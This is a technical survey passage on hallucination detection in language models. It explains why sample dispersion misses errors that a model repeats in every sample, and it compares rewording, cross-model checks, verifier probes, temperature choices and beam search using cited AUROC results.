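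The texts in a test collection, like its labels, can create false progress. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that a program that only compared texts detected hallucinations almost perfectly on widely used collections, with no access to the model's internal workings. These collections must therefore contain clues to which texts are false, whatever the model knows. The study then tested 22 detection methods on 12 open models under controlled conditions, and most of the established ones performed close to guessing. The consistent exceptions were two classifiers trained on the models' internal states, which users of a closed model cannot see.

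That result is much worse than the AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.78 for dispersion in Wang and Zhang's comparison. Wang and Zhang graded answers that the models had just generated, so clues in ready-made false answers can't explain their figures. But they adapted general question sets that are several years old, and they acknowledge that this can make it hard to tell whether a difference comes from a method or from the benchmark.

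## Errors that a model repeats in every sample

A dispersion score can have a high AUROC and still miss one kind of error entirely, because AUROC averages over all of a model's wrong answers. Dispersion can't reveal a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample, even if the wording differs. Tan, Sun and colleagues call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), and a wrong answer that varies across samples an inconsistent error. The second Skagen model's answer of 1890 would be a self-consistent error if the railway had arrived in 1889.

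### How often models repeat an error

Tan and colleagues took a model's answer to each question at temperature zero and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if an entailment model judged all 16 answers to mean the same thing. They tested nine open-weight models, five from Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), on TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ. One of these models, Llama 3.1 70B, graded the answers, and its grades differed from a human reader's in one of 300 cases.

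Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Comparing a larger model's samples therefore misses a greater share of its errors.

The counts of self-consistent errors depend on the sampling settings. If a wrong answer has a probability of 95% at temperature 0.5, all 15 samples give it 46% of the time, so some of these errors would vary if the researchers drew more samples. The low temperature also makes samples match more often. For a one-word answer with only one alternative, 95% at temperature 0.5 corresponds to 81% at temperature 1, where all 15 samples would match only about 5% of the time. A user who samples a closed model at a default temperature of 1 should therefore see fewer self-consistent errors than this experiment suggests. The comparison between model sizes is more reliable than the counts because every model had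 the same settings.

### What different detectors lose

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one set and all inconsistent errors in the other. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
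|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The fall from 0.88 to 0.46 looks dramatic, but it follows largely from how the researchers sorted the errors. Suppose the entropy comes from the same samples that they used for sorting. Every self-consistent error then has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. A correct answer with zero entropy ties with it and earns half a point, and any other correct answer loses to it. If t is the share of correct answers with zero entropy, then

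AUROC = t / 2

This AUROC can never exceed 0.5, however good the method is on other errors. An AUROC of 0.46 would mean that the samples all agreed on 92% of the correct answers. Semantic entropy reached 0.54 for one model, probably because the score used a separate set of ten samples or weighted the clusters by token probability. The sorting also makes semantic entropy look better on inconsistent errors, since it removes every wrong answer on which the samples agreed.

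The other detectors are more informative because their scores don't count disagreeing samples. Token probability is still closely related to agreement, since an answer that appears in every sample must have a high probability. The model's judgement of its own answer, where it is given the question and its answer and the score is the probability that it chooses "true" over "false", is less closely related. Across four models and both question sets, the AUROC of this judgement was 0.09 to 0.15 lower on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. For a classifier that uses the model's internal states, the AUROC was 0.06 to 0.14 lower when it was trained and tested on the same question set. Self-consistent errors thus resemble correct answers in the model's internal states as well as in its text.

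The resemblance is only partial. The model's judgement of its own answer averaged 0.66 on self-consistent errors, while semantic entropy averaged 0.46. Asking a model to check an answer can therefore give some information that more samples of the same answer cannot. A user without access to log-probabilities could ask the model for its judgement several times and count how often it replies "true".

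AUROC is an average over pairs of right and wrong answers, so the score on a mixture of errors is a weighted average. If a share s of the errors is self-consistent,

overall AUROC = s × (AUROC on self-consistent errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on inconsistent errors)

With the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy would score 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. A larger model could therefore be more accurate overall, yet its errors could be harder to detect from the dispersion of its samples.

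Evidence is mixed on whether dispersion ranks answers less well in larger models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that it tended to do so in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA. Tomov and colleagues found the opposite trend for semantic entropy in Gemma 3 on the same question set, but they ranked questions by how little probability the model gave to the correct answer rather than by whether a particular answer was right or wrong.

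### Misconceptions and outdated facts

Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by post-training, but they tested neither explanation. A model learns to continue text as people write it, so if most of the relevant text contains the same misconception, that misconception could become the model's most probable answer.

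The best evidence for this comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024) tested semantic entropy on 219 of these questions, chosen from subjects such as health and law because they have clear factual answers. The paper also tested semantic entropy on questions about little-known people and things, where a model that lacks the fact has to guess.

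| Model | Little-known subjects | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Dispersion worked well when the model had to guess and barely worked on misconceptions. This is consistent with the model repeating its misconceptions in every sample, but doesn't prove it. Variation among correct answers can also bring the AUROC near 0.5, which is how Hamidieh and colleagues explain their own weak results on TruthfulQA. Counting how many wrong answers were unanimous would distinguish the two explanations, but neither paper does so.

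A misconception also doesn't always become the model's most likely answer. One of the questions asks which cancer kills the most women in the United States. The answer is lung cancer, but many people would say breast cancer. Feng and colleagues estimated that Llama 3 70B gave lung cancer a probability of 0.75 and breast cancer 0.2, so the misconception makes a correct answer look uncertain.

Outdated facts should be even harder to detect. Suppose a company replaces its director after a model's training data ends. Nearly all the text that the model learned from names the old director, so the model will probably repeat that name in every sample. Learning the same text better would only make it repeat the name more consistently. This argument is based on how training works, and the experiments on repeated errors don't test it. Feng and colleagues used FreshQA, a question set that includes changing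 facts, but they kept only facts that change slowly or never and that dated from before 2022. The subject of a question is therefore a better warning than agreement between samples, and users should look up any answer that could have changed since training.

### Misleading wording and context

A model can also repeat a wrong answer to one wording of a question and answer another wording correctly. In an example from *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 was asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" and answered no in sample after sample, offering false divisors such as 7 and 13. It correctly answered yes when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one.

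Their method has the model write ten questions equivalent to the original and answer each one. It then compares each new question-and-answer pair with the original pair, because "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "no" to "Does 3691 have factors other than 1 and itself?" The score is the share of new pairs that disagree with the original.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 500 questions about prime numbers and 500 about whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college. On sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ordinary resampling had AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.56. Rewording raised both above 0.99. These figures overstate the benefit, because every number in the first set is prime and every correct answer in the second is "no". If rewording made a model say "yes" to every number, prime or not, the method would still get a perfect score on the first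 set. The researchers also wrote the wrong answers themselves.

The same sets do show how common repeated errors can be. When the researchers supplied only wrong answers, resampling flagged 48% of them on prime numbers for GPT-3.5, 38% for GPT-4 and 27% for Google's PaLM 2. On the senator questions it flagged between 18% and 30%. So in most cases, at least half the samples agreed with the false answer. These 2023 models often answered yes or no without working through the problem. A current model that tries the division first would probably avoid the error about 3691.

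Two other sets used questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with GPT-3.5 answers that people had labelled. Rewording raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA and from 0.71 to 0.77 on Natural Questions. These smaller improvements are better evidence, because the correct answers vary from question to question and the errors came from the model.

Feng and colleagues go further with their method DiverseAgentEntropy. They ask one model five questions that all require the same fact: the original, a paraphrase, and three that approach the fact from different angles. For the capital of France, one of these three is how the capital has influenced youth culture. The model answers each question in a separate conversation. Over several rounds, the researchers pair the conversations and share the question and answer from each with the other. In each conversation, the model can then keep or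 revise its answer to the original question.

The final score is an entropy over the five answers, in which a conversation has less weight the more often its answer changed. If there are R rounds and the answer in conversation j changed in rⱼ of them, that conversation's weight is proportional to R − rⱼ + 1. Suppose that after three rounds the answer has stayed at 1889 in four conversations, while in the fifth it has changed twice and ended at 1890. The weights are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2, so 1890 gets a share of 2/18, or 0.11. The entropy is 0.35 nats, compared with 0.50 if all five counted equally.

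When all five conversations in the experiment eventually agreed on the correct answer to a question, 11% to 33% of the first-round answers were still wrong, depending on the model and question set. The model could produce the right answer, but some versions of the question led it to a wrong one. In a sample of 45 such cases, the researchers linked 42% to a large change in wording, 22% to a wrong answer that was better known than the right one (such as Cristiano Ronaldo instead of Ali Daei), and 20% to added context that suggested another answer.

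Over all question sets, the method's AUROC was 0.83 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.71 for Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.79 and 0.69 for semantic entropy. The comparison is uneven because the method used about 25 requests per question and semantic entropy used only five samples. On TruthfulQA the method's AUROC was only 0.62 and 0.59, as one would expect if a misconception persists when the question changes. The conversations can also produce false agreement. On 50 questions that the models couldn't answer, such as ones with a false premise, they settled on the same wrong answer 10% of the time.

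Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration that context can cause a confident error, in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, one at temperature zero and five at temperature 0.5, and put them after one of two irrelevant introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students take a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The model then answered some of the questions incorrectly.

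The researchers then looked for the certainty threshold that separated these wrong answers from correct ones with the fewest mistakes. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above the threshold, whether certainty was measured by semantic entropy or by the probability of the first token. Post-training made the problem worse. About 20% of a base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

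Certain questions are prone to these errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the researchers collected the low-entropy errors under each introduction. Questions that appeared in both collections made up 17% of all the questions in either, compared with 3% for random selections of errors of the same size. A later paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), checked that the models had the knowledge by altering their internal activations. This reduced errors by up to 22% where the models had passed the knowledge test and by less than 8% where they had failed it.

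When a user removes the surrounding text and asks again, a confident error of this kind should change to the correct answer, because the experiment by design uses questions that the model answers correctly on their own. An outdated fact or a widespread misconception would remain after the same change. The table lists how well dispersion detects each kind of error when the prompt stays fixed.

| Kind of wrong answer | Result of resampling | Basis |
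|---|---|---|
| Guess that changes between samples | Detected | AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 in eight tests |
| Error caused by wording or context | Partly detected | 10% to 40% of such errors looked certain |
| Common misconception | Mostly missed | AUROC on TruthfulQA of 0.53 to 0.57 in the tests by Feng and colleagues and Hamidieh and colleagues, and 0.69 in Wang and Zhang's multiple-choice test |
| Outdated fact | Missed if the training text agreed on it | Argument only |
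| Any error identical in all samples | Missed | Follows from the definition |

### Asking other models

The main remedy is to compare the answer with answers from a different model. Models from different companies are trained on different data with different methods, so they may not make the same mistake. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a second model was necessary. They gave a neural network all the pairwise entailment scores between one model's samples and trained it on labelled questions to predict which answers were wrong. It barely outperformed the best existing formulas, such as the average pairwise distance and kernel language entropy. Another formula for the same samples is therefore unlikely to help much.

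When the network also received entailment scores between the model's answers and a second model's answers, its AUROC clearly improved. This happened even when the second model was the weaker of the two. A simple weighted average worked almost as well as the network:

U = (1 − λ) × (distance among the model's own answers) + λ × (distance to the second model's answers)

Hamidieh and colleagues use several other models and define three quantities. Aleatoric uncertainty, in their terms, is one minus the average similarity among the model's own answers, which is the degree score. Total uncertainty is one minus the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the comparison models. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference:

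epistemic = total − aleatoric

Suppose the second Skagen model always answers 1890, while four other models always answer 1890, 1889, 1889 and 1892, respectively. The aleatoric part is 0. Only one of the four also answers 1890, so the total and the epistemic part are both 0.75. If all four had answered 1890, every score would be 0.

The names overstate what the formula measures. The aleatoric part cancels when the two parts are added, so the total is only disagreement with other models. The epistemic part can also be negative. If the first Skagen model answers 1890 only 60% of the time and the others always answer 1890, the total is 0.40, the aleatoric part is 0.54 and the epistemic part is −0.14.

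The main experiment used five instruction-tuned open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each method had ten answers per question, either all from one model or two from each of the five. The AUROCs below are averages over the five models.

| Question set | One model's answers | Answers from five models |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.73 |
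| Grade-school mathematics | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Comparison with other models helped most on HotpotQA and very little on misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues also looked at the 5% of answers with the least dispersion, where self-consistent errors should be. Wrong answers in this group had clearly higher epistemic scores than correct ones. On TriviaQA, going from 5 to 20 samples from a single model raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.06, and one answer from each of the five models did better than 20 from any one of them.

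The size of the improvement is uncertain. The experiment used only 100 questions per set, and two of the paper's tables give different scores, 0.78 and 0.87, for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA with two answers from each model. The researchers also measured similarity with a general-purpose embedding, which can miss a conflict over a single name or date. This may have made the one-model baseline too weak, although the improvement on TriviaQA persisted when they used an entailment model instead.

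Disagreement with other models is a useful warning only when correct answers resemble one another. When models summarized news stories, they disagreed even when nothing was wrong, because they could write many different good summaries. Zhang and colleagues got mixed results when they used small open models to check GPT-3.5. On HotpotQA, a 33-billion-parameter checker that answered the reworded questions raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88, but on Natural Questions it lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.73. The checkers also often refused to answer the senator questions, so the method needs a rule for whether a refusal counts as disagreement.

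To save requests, Xue and colleagues propose calling the second model only when the first model's dispersion is in a middle range. Their rule accepts answers with low dispersion and rejects those with high dispersion without a second call. Low-dispersion answers are usually correct, but the rule leaves self-consistent errors unchecked. In the earlier calibration example of 400 questions, 30 of the 128 wrong answers were unanimous, and the rule would accept all 30. Sending the unanimous answers to the second model would better serve anyone who mainly worries about confident errors.

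### A classifier that needs only the answer's text

Tan and colleagues tried a different kind of second opinion. They give the question and the finished answer to a second model, called the verifier, and read its internal states as it processes them. A small classifier, or probe, learns from labelled examples which states accompany wrong answers. Their full method combines this probe with one on the model that wrote the answer:

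score = (1 − λ) × (probe on the answering model) + λ × (probe on the verifier)

The first probe cannot be used on a closed model because it needs the model's internal states. The second needs only the closed model's text, provided the verifier is an open model the user can run. Setting λ to 1 gives the version that works without access to the answering model.

The researchers report that the probe on Qwen2.5 7B's own states had an AUROC of 0.825 for the self-consistent errors that the model made on SciQ.

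| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

In this test, a large verifier worked better than the answering model's own states, and even a small one came close, so a user without access to those states would lose little. The method also needs only one answer from the closed model for each new question. However, it needs training examples, and here they came from the same question set as the test questions. Probes that Tan and colleagues trained on one set and tested on the other generally did worse. A user would therefore have to collect labelled answers from the closed model on the intended subject before relying on this method.

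### When models share the same mistake

Cross-checking works less well the more often the second model repeats the first model's error. Tan and colleagues give a figure for this overlap for only one pair of models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent error.

Larger comparisons are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same answer, and pairs of more accurate models did so more often. Some of the overlap had an obvious cause, such as a shared base model. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

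*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that all 37 models answered incorrectly. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. Across the 160 questions, the actual share was spread fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, and on some questions all 37 models chose the same wrong option. A few of these questions may have an error in the answer key, which would mark all 37 models wrong for choosing the correct option.

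*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5% and at least one model was correct on 98.4%. Weak models also lowered the vote's accuracy, but a majority of 15 fairly accurate models would almost always have been right if their errors had been independent.

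The figures of 9.6% and 87% don't measure the same thing. The chance that a second model repeats an error is a product:

P(repeats the error) = P(second model is also wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)

The Colombian figure covers only how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. If the second model is wrong on 40% of the first model's errors and chooses the same option in 87% of those cases, it repeats 35% of the errors. If it is wrong on only 12% of them, it repeats about 10%. The figure from Tan and colleagues also includes how often the second model is wrong, but it counts an error as repeated only if that model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. A single reply would probably match the error more often. Multiple-choice questions also increase the overlap. With four options, two models that both guess wrong would choose the same option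 a third of the time by chance.

The calibration example shows how overlap affects a check. Of its 200 unanimous answers, 170 were right and 30 were wrong. Suppose a second model agrees with 90% of the right answers and the user accepts only answers that both models give.

| Share of errors the second model repeats | Answers accepted | Wrong answers among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second model | 200 | 30 | 15% |
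| 10% | 156 | 3 | 1.9% |
| 35% | 163.5 | 10.5 | 6.4% |
| 60% | 171 | 18 | 10.5% |

The second model is useful in every row, but with 60% overlap, more than half of the confident errors remain. A stronger second model is wrong less often, which lowers the first factor in the product, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that when it is wrong, it is more likely to choose the same answer as the first model. Misconceptions and outdated facts should produce the most overlap, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. For these errors, a source that was written or checked independently is a better test than another model.

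### Evidence on closed and open models

Much of the detailed evidence comes from open models, because researchers can run them cheaply and inspect their internal states.

| Finding | Closed models tested | Open models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent errors persist as models grow | None | Nine, with 1 to 72 billion parameters |
| Rewording exposes repeated errors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B |
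| Irrelevant context causes certain errors despite knowledge | None | Mistral, Llama and Gemma, with 7 to 27 billion parameters |
| Other models' answers improve detection | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Several, with 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| A verifier's probe works without the answering model's internal states | None | Qwen2.5 7B |

On SimpleQA, comparison with other models raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test used about 100 questions, so the smaller improvement could be due to chance. The baselines were also low. Mbacke and colleagues obtained 0.77 on SimpleQA from dispersion alone, though they used a different model (GPT-4.1) and 20 samples.

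All the closed models in the table were frontier models when released, between 2022 and 2025, but none is among the strongest today. Neither their results nor the trend in Qwen and Llama models can show how often GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 repeats an error in every sample. Current closed models usually reason before they answer, which adds variation between samples and may also correct some errors.

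Measuring how often a model repeats an error in every sample doesn't require access to its weights. OpenAI collected suitable data when it asked several closed models each SimpleQA question 100 times, but it reported accuracy by answer frequency, not a count of unanimous errors. A user could run a similar test on a current model by drawing 15 answers to each of a set of labelled questions at the default settings. If 500 questions produced unanimous answers and 50 of those answers were wrong, the estimated error rate among unanimous answers would be 10%, plus or minus about 2.6 percentage points.

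## Experiments that change the temperature, the wording or the training

How often a model's samples agree depends on the sampling settings as well as on what the model has learned. Raising the temperature can make unanimous samples disagree without changing the model. Disagreement helps find errors only if it is greater on questions the model gets wrong than on those it gets right.

Temperature can change how much sampled answers vary without changing the error rate. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) found no statistically significant difference in accuracy on multiple-choice questions between temperatures 0 and 1.

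### The same scores at three temperatures

Suppose a model chooses between four years for when the railway reached Skagen, each written as a single token. The scores in the second column stay fixed while the temperature changes.

| Year | Score | T = 0.25 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 3 | 0.982 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| 1889 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.237 | 0.276 |
| 1892 | 1 | below 0.001 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
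| 1879 | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.102 |
| Entropy in nats | | 0.09 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Chance that ten samples all give 1890 | | 83% | 1.2% | 0.04% |

The model looks nearly certain at the lowest temperature and seems to be guessing at the highest. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) gives the limits of token entropy, which falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero and rises to the logarithm of the vocabulary size as the temperature grows without bound. These limits are the same for every question, so entropy at either extreme contains no information about what the model has learned. Interfaces that return log-probabilities typically calculate them at temperature 1, regardless of the sampling temperature, so scores based on the probability of a given answer avoid this problem.

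A high temperature doesn't expose a firmly held error either. Suppose 1890 leads each of the other three years by 8 points. Its probability is 99.9% at temperature 1 and 95% at temperature 2. Even at temperature 2, there is a 59% chance that all ten samples give 1890. These figures are the same whether 1890 is right or wrong.

Raising the temperature can help separate right answers from wrong ones if right answers tend to have larger leads. With a lead of 12 points instead of 8, ten samples at temperature 2 would all agree 93% of the time. At temperature 1, ten samples would agree at least 99% of the time with either lead, so most such questions would tie at zero entropy.

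However, a high temperature also makes irrelevant tokens more likely. Suppose 100,000 of them each score 20 points below the best token. Together they have a probability of 0.02% at temperature 1, 14% at temperature 1.5 and 82% at temperature 2. The model draws again at every position, so a long answer is more likely to include one. The samples then disagree even on questions the model can answer. Top-p and top-k sampling limit this effect.

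### How temperature affects error detection

In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on trivia, web search, biomedical and arithmetic questions. They drew five samples per question at fixed temperatures between 0.1 and 1, and graded a separate answer generated at 0.1. No single temperature worked best for every model and dataset. For Falcon-40B, semantic entropy ranked answers best at 0.6 on TriviaQA but at 0.3 on arithmetic. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, the best temperature on TriviaQA was 1.0, the highest they tested.

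Their remedy is to draw each sample at a different temperature. They describe this as random sampling from a distribution of temperatures, but they drew five values without replacement from a list of five, so every question had one sample at each of 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1. The table gives the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy, averaged over the sixteen pairs of model and question set.

| Choice of temperature | Mean AUROC |
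|---|---|
| Best fixed value for each pair, chosen on the test questions | 0.756 |
| One sample at each of five values | 0.738 |
| Fixed value that did best on other models and question sets | 0.722 |
| Fixed value chosen at random | 0.711 |

Choosing the wrong temperature therefore lowered the score by about 0.045 on average. This probably overstates the loss, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. The loss could still be large in a particular case. For Falcon-40B on arithmetic, the fixed temperature that did best elsewhere scored 0.626, while the mixture scored 0.750. Over all five uncertainty methods, the mixture fell short of the best fixed temperature by 3.8%, compared with 5.3% for the fixed temperature that did best elsewhere and 5.9% for a random one. But for the method in which the model sees the sampled answers and then judges whether its own answer is true,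 the mixture did worse on average than a random fixed temperature.

The best temperature may also lie above the range that Cecere and colleagues tested. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, researchers used about 60,000 questions with known answers from each question set to tune the temperature of three instruction-tuned models. Every tuned temperature was above 1 when confidence was based on the share of samples in each cluster.

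| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.26 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.80 | 2.41 | 1.75 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.18 | 1.70 | 1.09 |

For Qwen on TriviaQA, discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.849 at the tuned temperature, compared with 0.833 and 0.755 at the fixed temperatures of 0.5 and 1. The lowest figure is listed under temperature 1, which is surprising because the tuned value is 1.80, so the labels may be reversed. Tuning also reduced the calibration error of cluster shares on TriviaQA to 0.080, from 0.165 at the better fixed temperature. It did not improve calibration on SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer. The models already answered about 95% of those questions correctly, so the high agreement among their sampled answers was justified.

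Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, tested temperatures from 0.7 to 1.7 on two base models, using 500 questions from each of two sets. Their uncertainty score was the average dissimilarity between the returned answer and ten samples. They evaluated it with the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much answer quality improves when a user discards the most uncertain answers first, on a scale where random discarding scores 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

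| Temperature | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | Gemma 3 4B, CoQA | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.703 | 0.455 | 0.561 | 0.451 |
| 1.0 | 0.742 | 0.465 | 0.599 | 0.431 |
| 1.2 | 0.733 | 0.435 | 0.610 | 0.391 |
| 1.7 | 0.680 | 0.372 | 0.569 | 0.304 |

The best settings were between 0.7 and 1.2, below most of the tuned values for instruction-tuned models. This fits the theory that base models are calibrated at temperature 1 and that post-training narrows their answers, but the experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it. For example, Fadeeva and colleagues weighted each sample by its probability to undo part of the temperature's effect, which a user without log-probabilities cannot do. The scoring formula also mattered. The score for eccentricity, which uses similarities among all the answers, barely changed for Gemma on TriviaQA, from 0.689 at temperature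 1 to 0.690 at 1.7.

Lowering the temperature makes errors harder to detect from repeated samples. Simhi and colleagues found more wrong answers with low semantic entropy in Mistral models at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1, although some such answers remained at 1. Lin and colleagues also note that a temperature of 0.5 makes uncertainty harder to estimate from samples.

The effect also depends on the type of question. *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5's answers at several temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.4 increased semantic entropy on 26% of TriviaQA questions but on 78% of grade-school mathematics problems. Many of the trivia answers probably stayed in one cluster, while a mathematics problem usually requires several steps, each of which can vary.

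Song and colleagues propose judging uncertainty measures by how often they rise with temperature, because this needs no reference answers. Their measure rose on 93% of the TriviaQA questions. But a score that rises on every question, including those the model always answers correctly, may reflect the sampling settings more than the model's knowledge. This test can show that a measure responds to small changes in the spread of the samples, but not that it detects errors.

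### Searching for candidates instead of sampling them

Random sampling often returns the same text more than once. In tests of Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, Fadeeva and colleagues found that about 30% to 50% of samples repeated an earlier one for answers of two to four tokens, compared with about 17% for answers of eight or more. These repeats are useful when a user has only text, because their frequency is the estimate of an answer's probability. They add no information if the user can get the probabilities directly.

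Fadeeva and colleagues therefore replace random sampling with beam search. A beam search of width ten keeps the ten most probable partial answers at each step. It extends each with possible next tokens, calculates the probabilities of the longer texts, and again keeps the best ten. The result is ten different answers b₁ to b₁₀, each with a probability. If y is the answer that the user will receive and s is a similarity between 0 and 1, the uncertainty score is

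U = Σ wᵢ (1 − s(bᵢ, y)), with wᵢ = p(bᵢ) / Σⱼ p(bⱼ)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to 1890, 0.3 to 1889 and 0.1 to 1892, and returns 1890. The true dissimilarity is 0.4. An estimate from ten random samples has a standard error of 0.15, so it could easily be 0.2 or 0.6. If the three years are the only possible texts, beam search finds all of them and gives exactly 0.4 every time.

In practice, beam search misses some possible answers. If the answers it finds have a total probability of m, leaving out the rest can change the score by at most 1 − m. The standard error from M random samples is at most 1 / (2√M). Beam search is therefore certain to be more accurate, on average, when

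m > 1 − 1 / (2√M)

For ten answers the threshold is 0.842, and only 23% of the TriviaQA questions met it with Gemma 3 4B. The condition is stricter than necessary, though, because it assumes the worst case for beam search.

On six question sets, beam search raised the average prediction-rejection ratio of the dissimilarity score for all six models, but by only 0.001 to 0.046. The largest increase was from 0.206 to 0.252, for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. The improvement was negligible for answers of about seven tokens or more. On the four pairs of model and question set in the temperature table, beam search scored 0.771, 0.561, 0.623 and 0.502, higher than random sampling at any temperature. Some mixtures of beam search and random sampling scored slightly higher still, but the best mixture varied from test to test.

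Beam search gives a more precise estimate of the model's distribution without making that distribution more accurate. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.999, beam search can list nine alternatives, but their combined probability is at most 0.001.

The method also needs the probabilities of possible next tokens at every step, which the newest closed models do not return. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities from how often each answer appears, but this brings back the sampling error that beam search is meant to avoid. With a closed model, the nearest substitute is to ask for several candidate answers and a probability for each. This worked well on GPT-5-mini in Wang and Zhang's comparison, although the probabilities a model states may not match those it uses to choose tokens.

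### Changing the wording

*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) separates sampling with a fixed prompt, which measures variation in a model's output, from sampling with different prompts, which can measure sensitivity to wording. Combining all the answers can hide whether they vary within each wording or between wordings. Suppose two models each answer five wordings of the Skagen question five times, and both give 1890 fifteen times and 1889 ten times. The first always answers 1890 to three of the wordings and 1889 to the other two. The second gives 1890 three times and 1889 twice for every wording. Both have an entropy of 0.67 nats over all 25 answers, but repeating a single wording would reveal the disagreement only in the second model.

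Song and colleagues give a mathematical reason to vary the wording. Two versions of a question with the same meaning have the same correct answer, so any systematic difference between a model's answers to them is an error in at least one. They prove a version of this for a function with numerical inputs and a single numerical output. Let f* be the true function and f̂ the model's approximation. If small random changes of size σ move the input only in directions where f* stays approximately constant, then

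Var(f̂) / σ² ≈ ‖∇f̂‖² sin² θ

Here ∇f̂ is the direction in which the model's output changes fastest, and θ is the angle between it and the corresponding direction for the true function. The variance is near zero when the two directions match and grows as the model's output depends more on changes that should not affect it.

The formula also shows that rewording misses constant errors. If f̂ is always 5 higher than f*, the directions match, so θ is zero and the approximate variance is zero, even though every output is wrong. In text, the equivalent error is a misconception that the model repeats for every wording.

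Rewording can produce the same kind of spread as temperature. Suppose 1890 leads 1889 by g points and the model always chooses the higher score. Each new wording changes the lead by a random amount. If this amount follows a logistic distribution with mean zero and scale s, the model chooses 1890 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−g / s))

This is the softmax formula for two candidates at temperature s. If one candidate leads by 1 point, its probability is 73% when s is 1 and 88% when s is 0.5. The user cannot set s directly, because it depends on how strongly a change in wording affects the model. The effects of real changes in wording also may not average out to zero, since one phrase may consistently make a wrong answer more likely.

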